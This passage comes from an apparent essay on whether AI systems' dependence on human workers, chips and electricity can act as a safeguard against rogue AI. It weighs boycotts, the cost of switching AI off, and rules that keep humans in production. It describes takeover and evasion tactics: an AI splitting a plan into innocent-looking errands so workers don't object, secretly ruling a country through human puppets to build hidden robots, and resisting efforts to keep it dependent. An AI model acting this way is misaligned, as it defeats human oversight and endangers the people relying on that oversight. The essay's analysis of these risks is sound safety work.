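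Withholding labour also takes coordination. One person can lock a charging room, but a boycott fails if even one person takes the job. In the same sample, the median number of applicants per task was 29. Suppose 29 people learn that a rogue AI system is behind a job, and each has a 90% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 29 refuse is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. Each would have to be almost 98% likely to refuse for that chance to reach 50%.

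Many of the people a machine relies on wouldn't know what their work was for. An AI system can divide a plan into errands that look harmless, so the person who replaces a fuse or delivers a crate sees no reason to object. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that hiring sites will need filters that can spot combinations of innocent-looking steps. Simple checks would help in the meantime. Seven screening rules written by Mehta and Deshkumar flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with one false alarm. The site had no such checks at the time.

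Yamakawa suggests that AI systems might also force people to work for them, but he thinks people might instead work willingly if the AI's knowledge improved their lives. Willing cooperation seems the more likely way for the machines' dependence on people to fail as a safeguard, because comfortable workers have little reason to organise a strike.

### When people can't switch the machines off

People and machines can depend on each other. Cotra uses farming as an example in a later post on Planned Obsolescence. Farm machines would produce nothing without people, but yields would probably fall by well over 90% if people had to farm without them. So no government could switch off all its tractors without causing a famine, even though the tractors depend completely on people.

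AI is moving towards a similar position. RAND reported in July 2026 that governments, including the US government, were rapidly building AI into systems ranging from administration to national defence. As that continues, switching AI off becomes more disruptive, and owners will tolerate more suspicious behaviour before they do it.

Suppose an AI system would cause $100 million of damage if it were faulty and kept running, and switching it off for a week costs $1 million. The owner should switch it off if there is more than a 1% chance that it is faulty. Now suppose the owner has dismissed the staff who could do the work by hand, so that a week without the system costs $50 million. The owner now has reason to switch it off only if the chance of a fault is above 50%, even though the switch works as well as before.

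The most drastic countermeasures have the same problem. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what governments could do about a rogue AI system that had spread around the world. The options include shutting down the global internet and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics over a wide area. Both would harm hospitals, water companies and banks as well as the AI.

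*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that AI is more vulnerable than people because it needs a constant supply of electricity and they don't. Humanity could outlast AI in a long blackout, but modern cities need electricity to pump water and refrigerate food. Many people might die, so a government that knew this would hesitate to cut the power.

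*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people could permanently lose control without any attack, by handing over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back. Delegation doesn't have to end this way, because people may keep the right to make the final decisions, institutions that can change the arrangement, and other ways of getting the work done. The last of these is the easiest to lose by accident, because spare staff and manual procedures look like waste until somebody needs them. A company could find out how dependent it has become by running for a day without its AI systems, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

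### What dependence still buys

Dependence gives people time, even if it doesn't give them control. An AI system that took over tomorrow would need human help for years at least, and for decades if Lee is right. During that time it would have to keep the power stations staffed and avoid doing so much damage that its own chip supply collapsed. This makes any open conflict more harmful to the AI system as well as to people. Dependence protects people less if the system expects its operators to delete it anyway, because it then has little to lose.

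Machines' dependence on people should also make their preparations to do without people easier to notice. AI Impacts points out that people may struggle to tell whether a superintelligent system is deceiving them, but could easily see it making semiconductors or running its own electricity grid. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* adds that people would probably attack an ordinary robot industry before it was finished. In the essay's scenario, an AI system first takes secret control of one country through human puppets, then builds its robots there, partly underground. The essay says that even this industry would be difficult to hide, because it would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy.

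But AI systems might not have to hide it. If companies build automated mines and chip factories for profit, everyone will see them and few people will be alarmed. A visible robot industry works as a warning only if people have decided beforehand how much automation is too much. Cotra suggests that researchers map the whole process of producing AI, work out how many people it still needs, and track how that number changes. Lee would watch humanoids in particular. He expects specialised machines to take over 95–99% of the work in many jobs while a person does the rest, so he would see rapid growth in general-purpose robots as a sign that machines were taking over the remaining work too.

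### Keeping machines dependent on purpose

Yamakawa suggests that people might deliberately delay self-sufficient AI to keep the bargaining power that its dependence gives them. He warns that AI systems meant to keep themselves going might resist, and that the policy could entrench the conflict it was supposed to prevent. He thinks AI might avoid this conflict by helping to develop the technologies that would make it independent. People would then give up their bargaining power, which makes sense only if they already have good reason to trust the AI.

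The economic objection is more immediate. In her later post, Cotra defines three stages of automation by what happens when people leave an industry:

- Adequacy: machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly.
- Parity: removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if people left.

Chess has reached the third stage. A person paired with a chess program can draw against another program by deferring to their own program on every move, so the person is "pure deadweight". Cotra expects AI research to reach this stage first and the production of AI to follow, once there are enough robots. By that time, she writes, every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

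Before supremacy, a rule that kept people in the process would cost and change little, because companies would want many of them anyway. After supremacy, it would make every product slower to make or more expensive, and companies and countries that ignored it would gain an advantage. The pressure to drop the rule would therefore be strongest just when the rule began to matter. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee, by contrast, expects people and robots to remain complements for a long time. If he is right, there may be decades to agree on a rule before it becomes expensive.

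Such a rule could also preserve jobs without preserving any control. A worker who approves whatever the machine proposes is in the same position as the chess player. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that designers should treat human judgment as scarce and critical to safety, and use it where it matters most instead of just minimising how often people act. It recommends measuring whether the person in charge notices a planted error, and how that changes when the person is tired or watching several systems.

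A rule requiring people in a handful of advanced chip factories would affect the whole robot industry, because robots can't yet do without these chips and only a few companies can carry out each step of making them. The rule would be far cheaper than requiring a person in every warehouse, and easier for inspectors to check. But it would be a slow way to shut robots down, because if the people in those factories stopped work, only the supply of new chips would end. The chips already in use would take several years to wear out.
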